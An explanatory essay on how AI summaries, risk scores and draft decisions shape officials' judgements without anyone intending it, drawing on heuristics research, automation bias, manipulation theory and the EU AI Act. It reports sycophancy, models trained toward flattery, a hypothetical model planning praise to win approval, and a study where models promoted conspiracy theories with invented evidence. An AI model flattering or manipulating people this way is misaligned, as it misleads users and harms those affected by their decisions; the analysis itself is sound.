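# How AI outputs shape human beliefs and judgement without manipulative intent

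## Beliefs, judgements and heuristics: the background

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce much of what people read before they make a decision. An AI output is anything an AI system gives a person to read or use, such as a chatbot's answer to a medical question, a one-page summary of a case file or a hiring tool's score for an applicant. An output can change what its reader believes or decides, for better or worse, even when nobody designed it to persuade. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort.

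### A benefits appeal

Suppose an official is deciding a warehouse worker's appeal over unemployment benefits. She quit after her employer moved her to night shifts, and the agency refused her claim because she had left voluntarily. Before opening the 140-page file, the official reads three AI outputs, which he is free to ignore: a one-page summary, a score of 72 out of 100 for the risk that the claim is improper, and a draft decision upholding the refusal.

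The system can influence the official at five points. The first is selection, because a one-page summary must leave out most of the 140 pages. If it includes the two shifts she missed but omits the email in which she asked to stay on days, the official will weigh the shifts and never think about the email. The second is wording. "She abandoned her position" and "she left after a schedule change" describe the same event but leave different impressions. The third is the number he sees first. An official who sees 72 before any evidence starts out suspicious, and he may stay more suspicious than the evidence warrants. The fourth is the draft, which gives him a verdict he can sign in a moment, while writing a different one would take perhaps an hour. The fifth is the system's replies to him. If he types that this looks like an ordinary voluntary quit and the system agrees, he will feel surer of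 himself, although it might have agreed just as readily with the opposite view, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Nobody meant to hurt the worker. The developers wanted to save time, and the agency wanted shorter queues. Any of the five points could also work in her favour, since a good summary might highlight the email on page 112 that a tired official would have skimmed past.

The case is invented, but Nevada has built a similar assistant. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a government technology award, describes a tool that reads appeal documents and hearing transcripts and produces summaries and recommendations. Human referees keep full authority over every decision. The entry credits the tool with cutting turnaround times by up to 75 percent. That figure is somewhat doubtful, because The Nevada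 Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* later reported that the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals, some weeks before launch. In those tests, the tool at times cited the wrong Nevada law and did not use all of the appeal documents. The agency's director said both faults had since been fixed.

Nevada's contract with Google, which runs the tool, requires that state workers find its rulings correct nine times out of ten. At exactly that rate, a referee who signed every draft would get one appeal in ten wrong. The safeguard is the referee's own review, which an agency spokesperson said takes 10 to 30 minutes a case. State senator Skip Daly doubted that the review would stay careful. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," he told The Nevada Independent. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, employees said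 that an automated tool for speeding up claims review makes errors that can delay or deny benefits, Hogan (2026) reported in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*.

### Beliefs and judgements

A belief is something a person takes to be true, with more or less confidence. Many beliefs that matter for decisions concern uncertain things, such as a defendant's guilt or the future value of the dollar. People express these beliefs in phrases like "chances are" or, occasionally, as odds. A judgement is a conclusion someone reaches by weighing evidence where no fixed rule settles the matter. For example, a worker might quit after being moved to night shifts and then claim unemployment benefits. The official handling her claim may or may not believe that she asked to stay on days, and must judge whether the move gave her good cause to quit. A formula fixes her weekly payment,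 so the amount is neither a belief nor a judgement.

The distinction matters because an output can change a judgement without containing one. A summary without a recommendation can still determine the outcome of the appeal if it leaves out the email. An official who would never rely on a machine to define "good cause" may still accept its account of the facts without checking, and that account may be enough to determine his decision.

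### Two views of mental shortcuts

People rarely weigh all the available information when they make a judgement. They often use heuristics, mental shortcuts that answer a hard question using only a little of that information. The modern study of heuristics owes most to the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. Their paper *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) compares heuristics to the way people judge distance. The more sharply we see an object, the closer it seems. This rule has some validity, but it makes people overestimate distances in fog and underestimate them on very clear days. These errors are systematic, so someone who knows the shortcut can predict their direction.

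In one of their experiments, participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some had heard that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the numbers were the reverse. By the rules of probability, the odds of "engineer" should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high for the first set of participants, but both sets gave essentially the same answers. They judged by how much the sketch sounded like an engineer and neglected how many engineers there were. One sketch, of a married man of 30 who was able, motivated and well liked, was deliberately uninformative. People put the chance that he was an engineer at 50 percent whichever mix they had heard about, yet participants who got no sketch correctly answered 70 or 30 percent. A few sentences of irrelevant description led people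 to ignore a statistic they knew how to use, and fluent summaries may carry a similar risk.

Tversky and Kahneman described two further shortcuts. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and they estimate quantities by adjusting from a starting value. Even researchers with extensive statistical training, who avoided the elementary mistakes, made similar ones on subtler problems when they relied on intuition. Several of the errors persisted when people were rewarded for correct answers.

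Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues start from the same observation but reach a more favourable conclusion. In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) describe heuristics as efficient processes that ignore part of the information, which can make a judgement more accurate than weighing and adding everything would. This happens especially when the outcome is hard to predict and there are few past cases. A complicated rule fitted to a handful of cases picks up chance features as well as the real pattern, and a simple rule is less prone to this error. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) call the study of where a given heuristic succeeds or fails "ecological rationality". For example, someone who is asked which of two foreign cities is larger and picks the one she has heard of will usually be right, because large cities get talked about more. The same heuristic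 would not help her judge which city has the higher altitude.

The two camps are closer than their reputations suggest. Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "quite useful" in general. The camps disagree mainly about the standard for judging people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman compared the answers with those of probability theory and counted departures as errors. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier reply that the assumptions behind such models often fail in real decisions, so only testing can show whether a heuristic does worse than a more elaborate method.

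Both views fit the benefits official. Say he adopts the rule "sign the draft", that the drafts are right in 90 appeals out of 100, and that he would be right in 80 on his own. The rule then improves his record by ten appeals. But look only at the ten appeals with a wrong draft: he might have decided eight of them correctly alone, and now he decides none correctly. The figures are made up, but the structure is general. The same habit helps or harms depending on whether the output happens to be right, and an average over all appeals can conceal the harm completely. (Whether AI outputs really work on people as heuristics do is a further claim, and it needs evidence of its own.)

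### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theory is the usual explanation for why a capable person would stick with the shortcut. Güss and Powell (2026) rank it among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology. It divides thinking into a fast, intuitive, effortless kind, such as working out half of $100, and a slow, deliberate, effortful kind. These are often called System 1 and System 2.

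*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) illustrates the theory with two trays of marbles. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. You win a prize if you draw a red marble. The small tray gives a 10 percent chance and the large one 9 percent, yet people often choose the large tray because nine red marbles look better than one. On the standard account, people intuitively favor the large tray and can take the ratio into account only by deliberating, and most avoid that effort once they have an answer.

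De Neys thinks this account wrongly assumes that intuition cannot produce the deliberate answer. If it couldn't, hurrying people or making them memorise something while they reason should reliably block that answer. Early studies found roughly this, but later and larger ones often did not, and the effects that remain look small. In one pooled analysis that De Neys cites, manipulations that limited deliberation or favoured intuition raised the share of cooperative choices by an average of 3.1 percent. The account also makes it hard to see what would prompt a person to stop trusting the first answer and start deliberating. If intuition gives no hint of the better answer, the person would seem to need to have deliberated already.

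Others object to the division itself. Evans and Stanovich (2013), who defend the theory, quote critics who find the evidence for it insufficient, and others who hold that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules and need no separate systems. Sherman and Klein (2023), in *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, argue that the approach is useful but does not describe behaviour accurately. That position seems reasonable. "Fast" and "slow" are useful words for how much effort someone spends, but they explain much less well why the official signed. A slow judgement is not necessarily an independent one either, since he could spend half an hour on the file looking for reasons to agree with the draft.

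### Anchoring, framing and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or verdict to pull the judgement that follows towards it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who got the number 10 and 45 percent among people who got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

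Framing is the effect that the wording, order or selection of accurate information has on people's judgement. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of every 100 people survive an operation, or that 10 of every 100 die. The facts are identical, but patients tend to find the first version more encouraging.

Automation bias is the tendency, despite available evidence, to follow automated advice that is wrong or to miss a problem that the automation fails to flag. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a false warning, or overlook a failing one because no warning light came on. The bias predates modern AI. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe both forms of it among people using conventional automation in aviation and monitoring tasks.

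These effects overlap in practice. The official's risk score is both a first number and a piece of advice. A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any movement towards its number is an error. But a risk score may carry a lot of information about a claim, so moving towards it could be right. To tell good use of evidence from bias, an experimenter has to record the movement and also know the correct answer.

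### What an experiment can show

Suppose a researcher finds that officials who use the risk score refuse more appeals than officials who don't. The score may be responsible, but the busiest offices or the strictest officials may also have been more likely to adopt it, or the offices that use it may receive weaker appeals. A randomised experiment removes these other explanations. The researcher gives the same files to, say, 400 officials and randomly selects which of them see the score. The two groups should then be alike on average in strictness, workload and everything else except the score, so a difference in their decisions comes from the score or from luck. Differences due to luck tend to be smaller in larger groups. The result is an average for those officials and those files. It does not show which individuals changed their minds, and it may not apply to an office where officials have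 a backlog and a real claimant in front of them.

Researchers express the size of such a difference in two main ways. Where the outcome is a yes or a no, they use percentage points. If officials without the score grant 50 percent of appeals and officials with it grant 42 percent, the effect is a fall of 8 percentage points. (In relative terms that is a 16 percent drop, which sounds twice as large and describes the same decisions.)

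Where the outcome is a rating on a scale, a common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If officials rate the strength of the worker's appeal on average at 60 out of 100 without the score and at 52 with it, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 8/20, or 0.4. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that about 66 percent of the officials who did not see the score rate the appeal above the average of those who did. With no effect, it would be 50 percent.

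The conventional labels are a poor guide to an effect's importance. An effect of 3 percentage points is hard to notice in any one office, but in an agency that decides 100,000 appeals a year it changes the outcome of 3,000. Statistical significance doesn't measure importance either. A result is significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, and with enough participants even a trivial difference will be significant.

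## Influence without intent, and how it differs from manipulation

Influence without intent occurs when an AI output changes a person's belief or judgement, although nobody designed or prompted the system to produce that change. An experiment can show that a risk score led officials to refuse more appeals, but not whether anyone intended that effect.

The change is relative to what the person would have concluded without the output, or with a different one. If the official would have refused the appeal anyway, the draft refusal did not change his judgement, though it may have made him surer of it. The words "that change" limit intent to cases where somebody aimed at the particular change, such as making officials more inclined to refuse people who quit over a shift change. A general aim of changing what readers believe does not count. Every developer of a summary tool has that aim, so if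 it counted, no AI output would ever influence anyone without intent.

One output can therefore produce both intended and unintended changes. The agency uses the score of 72 to inform the official that the claim is risky. The score may also lead him to read the worker's testimony less charitably, which the agency does not intend. An unintended change can also work in the worker's favour, so the influence is not necessarily harmful.

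### Whose intent?

Several parties could have an aim: the developer who builds the system, the deployer who sets it up for others (here, the agency), the user, and arguably the model itself. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on chatbots, notes that one could impute intent to an AI system from its designers, the product, the user or its foreseeable effects, though foreseeability is closer to negligence than to intent.

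The developer, the agency and the official can have different intentions. Suppose the agency is over budget and adds a hidden instruction to stress any ground for refusal. The developer sold a neutral tool and the official doesn't know about the instruction, but the influence is intentional because the agency wants more refusals. Or suppose the official has already made up his mind and asks the tool for the strongest case against the worker, to persuade a colleague. Now only the official intends to influence anyone. If the memo also hardens his own view, his request has affected him in a way he didn't intend.

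Intent can be defined without settling whether a model is conscious. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023), quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), says that a system intends a behaviour if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. A model would meet this test if it praised the official because it had worked out that praise would get its draft approved, even if no human wanted the praise, but not if it praised him only because praise was common in its training data.

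"Nobody" has to cover all four parties, or an influence would count as unintended merely because the developer didn't intend it. This makes the definition hard to apply from outside. Two officials could read identical slanted summaries, one caused by a hidden instruction and the other by a quirk of training. The effect on them would be the same, and neither official could see the system's history, which is all that distinguishes the two cases.

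### Persuasion and nudging

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as an attempt to influence someone by offering reasons that the person can evaluate. Coercion removes options until only one is sensible. In both cases, the target usually knows that someone is trying to influence them. A nudge, a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, is a deliberate change to the setting in which people choose, such as putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria.

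People persuade, coerce and nudge on purpose. Influence without intent can look just like persuasion or a nudge to the person being influenced. A summary full of good reasons can convince an official, and a ready-made draft can steer him, even if nobody meant to influence him.

Some defenders of nudging argue that a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, so choosing the order deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the closing door so that he misses his interview. Jones's intent affects how much we should blame him, but it matters less to the rival, who would miss the interview even if the bump were an accident.

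Lack of intent may even make influence stronger. People tend to become more critical when they recognise an attempt to persuade them, and Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that conversational AI shows few signs of one. A chatbot, for example, has no visible commission to earn. Maynard calls its fluency and helpfulness "honest non-signals" because they are real but don't carry the information they would in a person, who usually needs knowledge to talk fluently about a hard subject. This argument is a hypothesis, and Maynard accepts that bypassing people's scrutiny can be beneficial when the content is accurate.

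### A study of intended persuasion

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate persuasion in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a written discussion with a chatbot told to argue either for the theory or against it, after which participants rated their belief again.

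The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size was not statistically significant. Ordinary GPT-4o, in the second experiment, had much the same effect: up 11.9 points and down 12.9. The averages conceal one difference. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. (None of the experiments had a group that talked about something unrelated, but earlier work with this method found almost no change in such groups.)

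Participants were poor at noticing when the model was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments for the theories somewhat better than its arguments against them (4.11 to 3.84 on a five-point scale) and judged the two versions about equally unbiased.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent, and the rise in belief shrank to about 4.6 points. Its arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points. The rise shrank partly because GPT-4o didn't promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. But belief still rose, because a model can mislead with true statements by picking suggestive facts and omitting their context. A badly made summary can do the same by accident, so checking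 each sentence for accuracy won't reveal whether anyone meant to mislead.

The fourth experiment gave four then-frontier models permission to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21 percent of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. This was the opposite of the instructed effect, though OpenAI's developers may well have wanted it.

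People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users moved less, as did more educated people, though only modestly. This is in tension with Maynard's speculation that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, although Maynard is concerned with influence that nobody intends. The effect was also reversible. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the model's false claims lowered belief to about 6 points below its starting level. That correction depended on somebody knowing what was false, and when influence is unintended, often nobody knows that there is anything to correct.

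### What counts as manipulation

The models in that study had instructions to change minds, and some used false claims to do it, so most people would call the result manipulation. The label is much less clear when a system misleads people without anyone instructing it to. Some philosophers' definitions of manipulation require a manipulator with intent, while others arguably don't.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions, such as anchoring and framing effects. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. On this account, a score that pushes the official towards refusal does not manipulate him unless somebody put it there for that purpose, even if he never notices its effect. Susser and colleagues observe that people who find out they have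 been manipulated feel "played". The official might be just as annoyed to learn of the score's effect, though nobody had intended it.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation is often visible. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed, but this explanation seems weak here because the father's aim is obvious throughout. Influence can also be hidden without being manipulative, as when a nurse assisting at your operation affects you without your noticing.

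In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on what matters less. On his account, manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 version in which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. This also covers pressure, where the mistake is to give in against one's own better judgement.

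An official who dwells on two missed shifts and never thinks about the email has the fault of attention that Noggle describes, but nobody tried to cause it. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, likewise reads Noggle as requiring a manipulator to influence someone intentionally. So Noggle would probably not call the summary manipulative, but his list of faults is still a good guide to the damage that unintended influence can do.

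Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator does not choose a method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. *Rethinking Manipulation*, also by Klenk, gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not want to deceive anyone, but they don't choose what to share by whether it informs. The paper also explains why "indifference" has replaced the earlier term "carelessness", which suggested laziness and fitted clever schemers badly.

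This account could apply to an AI system that nobody built to mislead. Suppose a company picks the version of its chatbot that keeps people talking longest, without asking whether its answers help them see what is true. On Klenk's view that looks like manipulation, and Klenk allows that the technology itself, as well as the firm, might count as the manipulator. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a Cardiff University blog post by Klenk, confines the discussion to "non-accidental" influence, so the account does not make every accidental effect manipulative. It may still be too broad. Someone who dresses well for an interview chooses clothes to make an impression rather than to reveal reasons, and few people would call that manipulation.

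Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Their treatment of incentive makes it something researchers can analyse. They draw a diagram of what affects what, and look for a path that runs from the system's output through a person's state to the system's reward. For a chatbot that learns from ratings, the path would be:

answer → user's opinion of the answer → rating → reward

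A system has an incentive to change its user if doing so would increase its reward and it is able to do so. Carroll and colleagues expect this to be common among systems that can easily influence people, because their rewards often depend on what people do. A recommender system, for example, may have an incentive to make its users more predictable. Such an incentive can exist without intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense, since training can reinforce behaviour that pleases people even if the model never plans to please them. Franklin and colleagues add that covertness is a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation, because some manipulation, such as guilt-tripping, can be done openly.

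The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, doubts that there is a sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence. In Cohen's view, cases resemble clear examples of manipulation to varying degrees, and intent is one feature among several. This seems right for many AI outputs. It also means that influence without intent can't be defined as all influence that isn't manipulation. Whether anyone intended a change is a question about how it came about, which is separate from the dispute over whether manipulation requires intent.

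### Four hard cases

A default summary can have a slant that nobody chose. The official's tool, for example, quotes employers' records more often than workers' messages, perhaps because its training data contained more records. (Researchers have used AI-written history summaries to study the effect of slanted defaults.) No human aimed to make the official harsher, and the model did not plan to, so this is a clear case of influence without intent. Neither Susser and colleagues nor Noggle would call it manipulation. Klenk's answer would depend on how the developer chose the summaries. A developer who tested only whether readers liked them was arguably indifferent to whether they brought out the facts that mattered, while one who tested for that was not.

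A model that learns to flatter is harder to classify. Developers commonly have people rate a chatbot's answers and then train the model towards whatever earns high ratings. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model will agree more. The developer wanted helpful answers, but the flattery is less accidental than the slant in the summary, because training selected it for its effect on people. The model has the incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe, but it has intent only if it plans around the user's reaction, and showing that takes evidence about how it reaches its answers. Without such evidence, an official who becomes overconfident because of the flattery has been influenced without intent. That is little reassurance, and on Klenk's account the flattery is probably manipulation anyway.

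Suppose the supplier learns from an audit that the tool's summaries favour employers, and leaves them as they are. Knowing about an effect is different from aiming at it. A dentist knows that the drill will hurt but does not drill in order to cause pain. If a fix would be expensive and the supplier would be glad to see the slant disappear, the influence is still unintended, though the supplier is now more to blame for it. But if the supplier keeps the slant because agencies that refuse more claims renew their contracts, the influence has become intentional, even though the output is the same. A reasonable test is whether the supplier would object if the slant disappeared.

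An accurate forecast can have both intended and unintended effects on people. If a model gives an 80 percent chance of rain and a reader takes an umbrella, the forecasters have openly given the reader a good reason to act, as they meant to. This is ordinary informing, not manipulation or influence without intent. But suppose a model correctly gives a candidate a 90 percent chance of winning, and some of the candidate's supporters therefore decide not to vote. The forecasters meant to change people's beliefs about the race but not their judgement about whether to vote, so the effect on that judgement is influence without intent, even though the forecast was accurate.

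### The European Union's rule

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, can prohibit an AI system that distorts people's behaviour even if that was not the objective. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", if either their aim or their result is a material distortion of people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. Violators face fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

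This provision has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. An amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 did not change the wording of point (a), but it added two prohibitions to Article 5, on sexual images of real people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and the new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

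The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, largely remove that requirement. The Commission reads "purposefully manipulative" as covering techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choice or that "objectively aim" to do so. The prohibition can therefore cover a system that manipulates people without any human intending it, for example because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human ratings. An intention to distort behaviour is enough to meet that part of the test, but is not necessary. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot intended to keep people healthy pushes some users to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if serious harm is reasonably likely and the provider has not taken appropriate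 precautions.

The ban exempts "merely incidental" manipulation, provided that the provider has taken appropriate measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. A chatbot that invents facts by mistake may also fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. Accuracy isn't a complete defence, because the Commission cites case law under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision.

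A provider's knowledge can also matter. On the neighbouring ban on exploiting vulnerable people, Article 5(1)(b), the Commission says that a system with an inadvertent bias against poor people does not automatically exploit them, but that a provider should count as exploiting them if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates and that significant harm is likely, and still fails to correct it. A supplier who knowingly leaves a slant in its system is in a similar position.

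If the benefits official worked in an EU country, the worker's loss could qualify as harm to "another person", even though the system influenced only the official. A slanted summary would still probably fall outside Article 5(1)(a), because it would be hard to show that an unplanned slant was a manipulative or deceptive technique. The Act's main approach to tools that assess entitlement to benefits is to class them as high-risk, which subjects them to other duties, including human oversight under Article 14.

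## Does an AI output work like a cognitive heuristic?

Knowing that nobody intended an output to change someone's judgement doesn't explain how it did so. One explanation is that AI outputs work on people much as heuristics do. The argument runs as follows:

1. A heuristic replaces a hard question with an easier one.
2. "What does the AI say?" is an easier question than "What is true here?"
3. An output's fluency, speed and apparent authority prompt people to make this replacement without much reflection.
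4. The output also fixes which options and reasons people consider at all.
5. So AI outputs structure judgement as heuristics do.

Each premise is at least partly right, but the conclusion conflates a person's habit of following the AI with the output that the person follows.

### Replacing the question

Many heuristics replace one question with another. People who read the sketches of engineers and lawyers seem to have swapped "How likely is he to be an engineer?" for "How much does he sound like one?" In anchoring, people still answer the original question but from a bad starting point, as those who watched the wheel of fortune did. An official who signs a draft because its recommendation is "refuse" has probably replaced his question. If a risk score of 72 makes him read the file a little more suspiciously, he is still answering the original question, so that effect needs a separate explanation.

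Asking the AI is usually easier than reading the evidence, since a verdict takes seconds to read and a 140-page file takes hours. People can rely on the AI to evaluate information as well as provide it. Maynard gives the example of users who ask a chatbot whether an argument is good or whether they should trust a source.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka likens misplaced reliance on automation to the misuse of "other decision making heuristics". In an experiment on how far people will go along with a machine, run long before today's chatbots, 80 undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed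 to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. But aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none. Across these twelve events, aided students responded correctly to fewer than six on average and unaided students to almost all, so the whole benefit came from the other 88 events.

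These results fit the idea that people replace a hard question with an easier one, but inattention may also have played a part. The accurate gauges were on the same screen, so a shortcut would have saved the students little more than a glance. They may have been looking elsewhere, because the joystick task needed constant attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that automation bias depends on attention as well as on biased decision-making. A student who missed an unannounced event may not have answered an easier question, because nothing prompted them to consider any question.

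People can follow even a wrong instruction without taking a mental shortcut. Skitka distinguishes people who act without looking at the other instruments from people who look at them and discount what they see. The first group ignores information, as users of heuristics do, while the second has all the information but gives too much weight to the machine. An official who signs a bad draft could be doing either, and we can't tell which from the signature.

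### Fluency and authority

Maynard's account of why people accept AI outputs so readily starts from a theory by Dan Sperber and colleagues. They hold that people check what others tell them as they take it in, which they call epistemic vigilance. Listeners look for reasons to doubt, such as a speaker's hesitation or obvious self-interest, or a clash with what they already know. If they find none, they provisionally accept the message. Maynard's Cognitive Trojan Horse hypothesis is that conversational AI may get past this check because it gives so few of the usual reasons for doubt.

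On this view, even a perfectly accurate chatbot could cause problems, because people may stop examining its answers. Someone who gets a hundred good answers and examines none of them will probably treat the next one the same way. Tests of the chatbot's accuracy would not reveal this change in behaviour.

Decent evidence supports one part of the hypothesis. Psychologists have found that statements seem truer when they are easier to process. According to the research Maynard cites, this can happen even when people know a statement is false, and explicit warnings don't remove the effect. But this research was about statements in general, not AI outputs. Maynard acknowledges that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly, and suggests comparing AI text with equally fluent human text, or adding hesitations and hedges to see whether people become more careful.

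Maynard also expects the effect to be weaker when people know the subject well, compare the output with other sources, deliberate over a high-stakes decision or get clear feedback about the AI's errors. The benefits official has expertise and knows that his decision matters, which should protect him somewhat, but he may get very little feedback. If he wrongly refuses a worker's appeal and the worker gives up, nobody tells the official about the mistake. People could also learn to be warier of chatbots, as they learned to discount advertising.

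The idea that machines carry a special authority comes from communication research. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) proposed that features of digital media trigger rules of thumb about what to believe. One is the "machine heuristic": if a machine chose a news story, the choice must be "objective in its selection and free from ideological bias" (Sundar's wording, quoted in Waddell, 2026, *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic*). Sundar doesn't endorse the rule, and told Project Information Literacy in an interview that it "may not always be appropriate to apply".

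People differ in how strongly they hold this belief. *Machine heuristic* (2024) reports three surveys of 1,129 participants in total that produced a seven-item scale for measuring it. The descriptions of machines that contribute to the belief include "expert", "efficient" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous", so calling something a machine doesn't always make it sound better.

One experiment suggests that people don't defer to something just because it is labelled "AI". Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a tweet containing an accurate or inaccurate claim, on the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic gave higher ratings for credibility, objectivity and accuracy. But whether the profile was human or AI made no significant difference overall. The researchers found a difference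 only among strong believers, in an analysis they added afterwards. A study of this size could easily miss a small effect, and a tweet gives readers much less to go on than a conversation with a chatbot.

The students in Skitka's study estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so exaggerated faith in the machine can't be the whole explanation. Convenience may matter more, or the fact that the aid gave its answer first. Speed probably has a similar effect, because an answer that arrives within seconds reaches people before they have formed their own.

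### System 0 and the missing email

The claim that outputs fix what people consider has its fullest statement in a proposal about the structure of thought. Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024), in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, place AI alongside the fast System 1 and the slow System 2 as a "system 0". It lies outside the individual mind and prepares the material that the other two work on. (The later Tri-System Theory also gives AI a place of its own beside intuition and deliberation.)

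This seems right about selection. If the summary omits the worker's email, the usual advice to slow down and think would not help the official unless he also opened the file.

It's less clear that this makes the output similar to a heuristic. Some heuristics do narrow what people consider. Someone who judges how common burglaries are by the examples that come to mind will overlook the ones that don't. But those examples are still in her memory, and she might recall more of them if she tried. The official has never seen the email, so he would lack that evidence even if he weighed everything in front of him perfectly.

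A more basic objection is that a heuristic is a person's own procedure, while an output comes from outside. One reply is that the mind extends beyond the skull. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) counts technologies, media and AI systems as "integral components of our baseline reasoning system". Università Cattolica's *The case for human AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, a summary of the original proposal, likewise calls such tools real extensions of the human mind. Jara-Ettinger, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, doubts that AI has changed people so deeply, and asks whether those who don't use ChatGPT are "really fundamentally that different".

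The objection has a simpler answer that doesn't depend on where minds end. The heuristic is the rule "go with what the AI says", which is in the person's head, and the output is the cue that the rule uses. Similarly, when someone picks the foreign city she has heard of, the familiar name is the cue and her heuristic is the rule for choosing. So an AI output isn't really a heuristic, though it can serve as a cue for one. Separately, it can also limit the evidence available to every other kind of thinking.

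This distinction matters in practice because two officials can read the same draft and apply different rules to it. One might sign whatever looks reasonable, while the other checks every date. An agency could make decisions more accurate by changing the rule officials use, without changing the software. But if the draft leaves out an email, being more sceptical will help only if it leads the official to check the file.

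### When deferring makes sense

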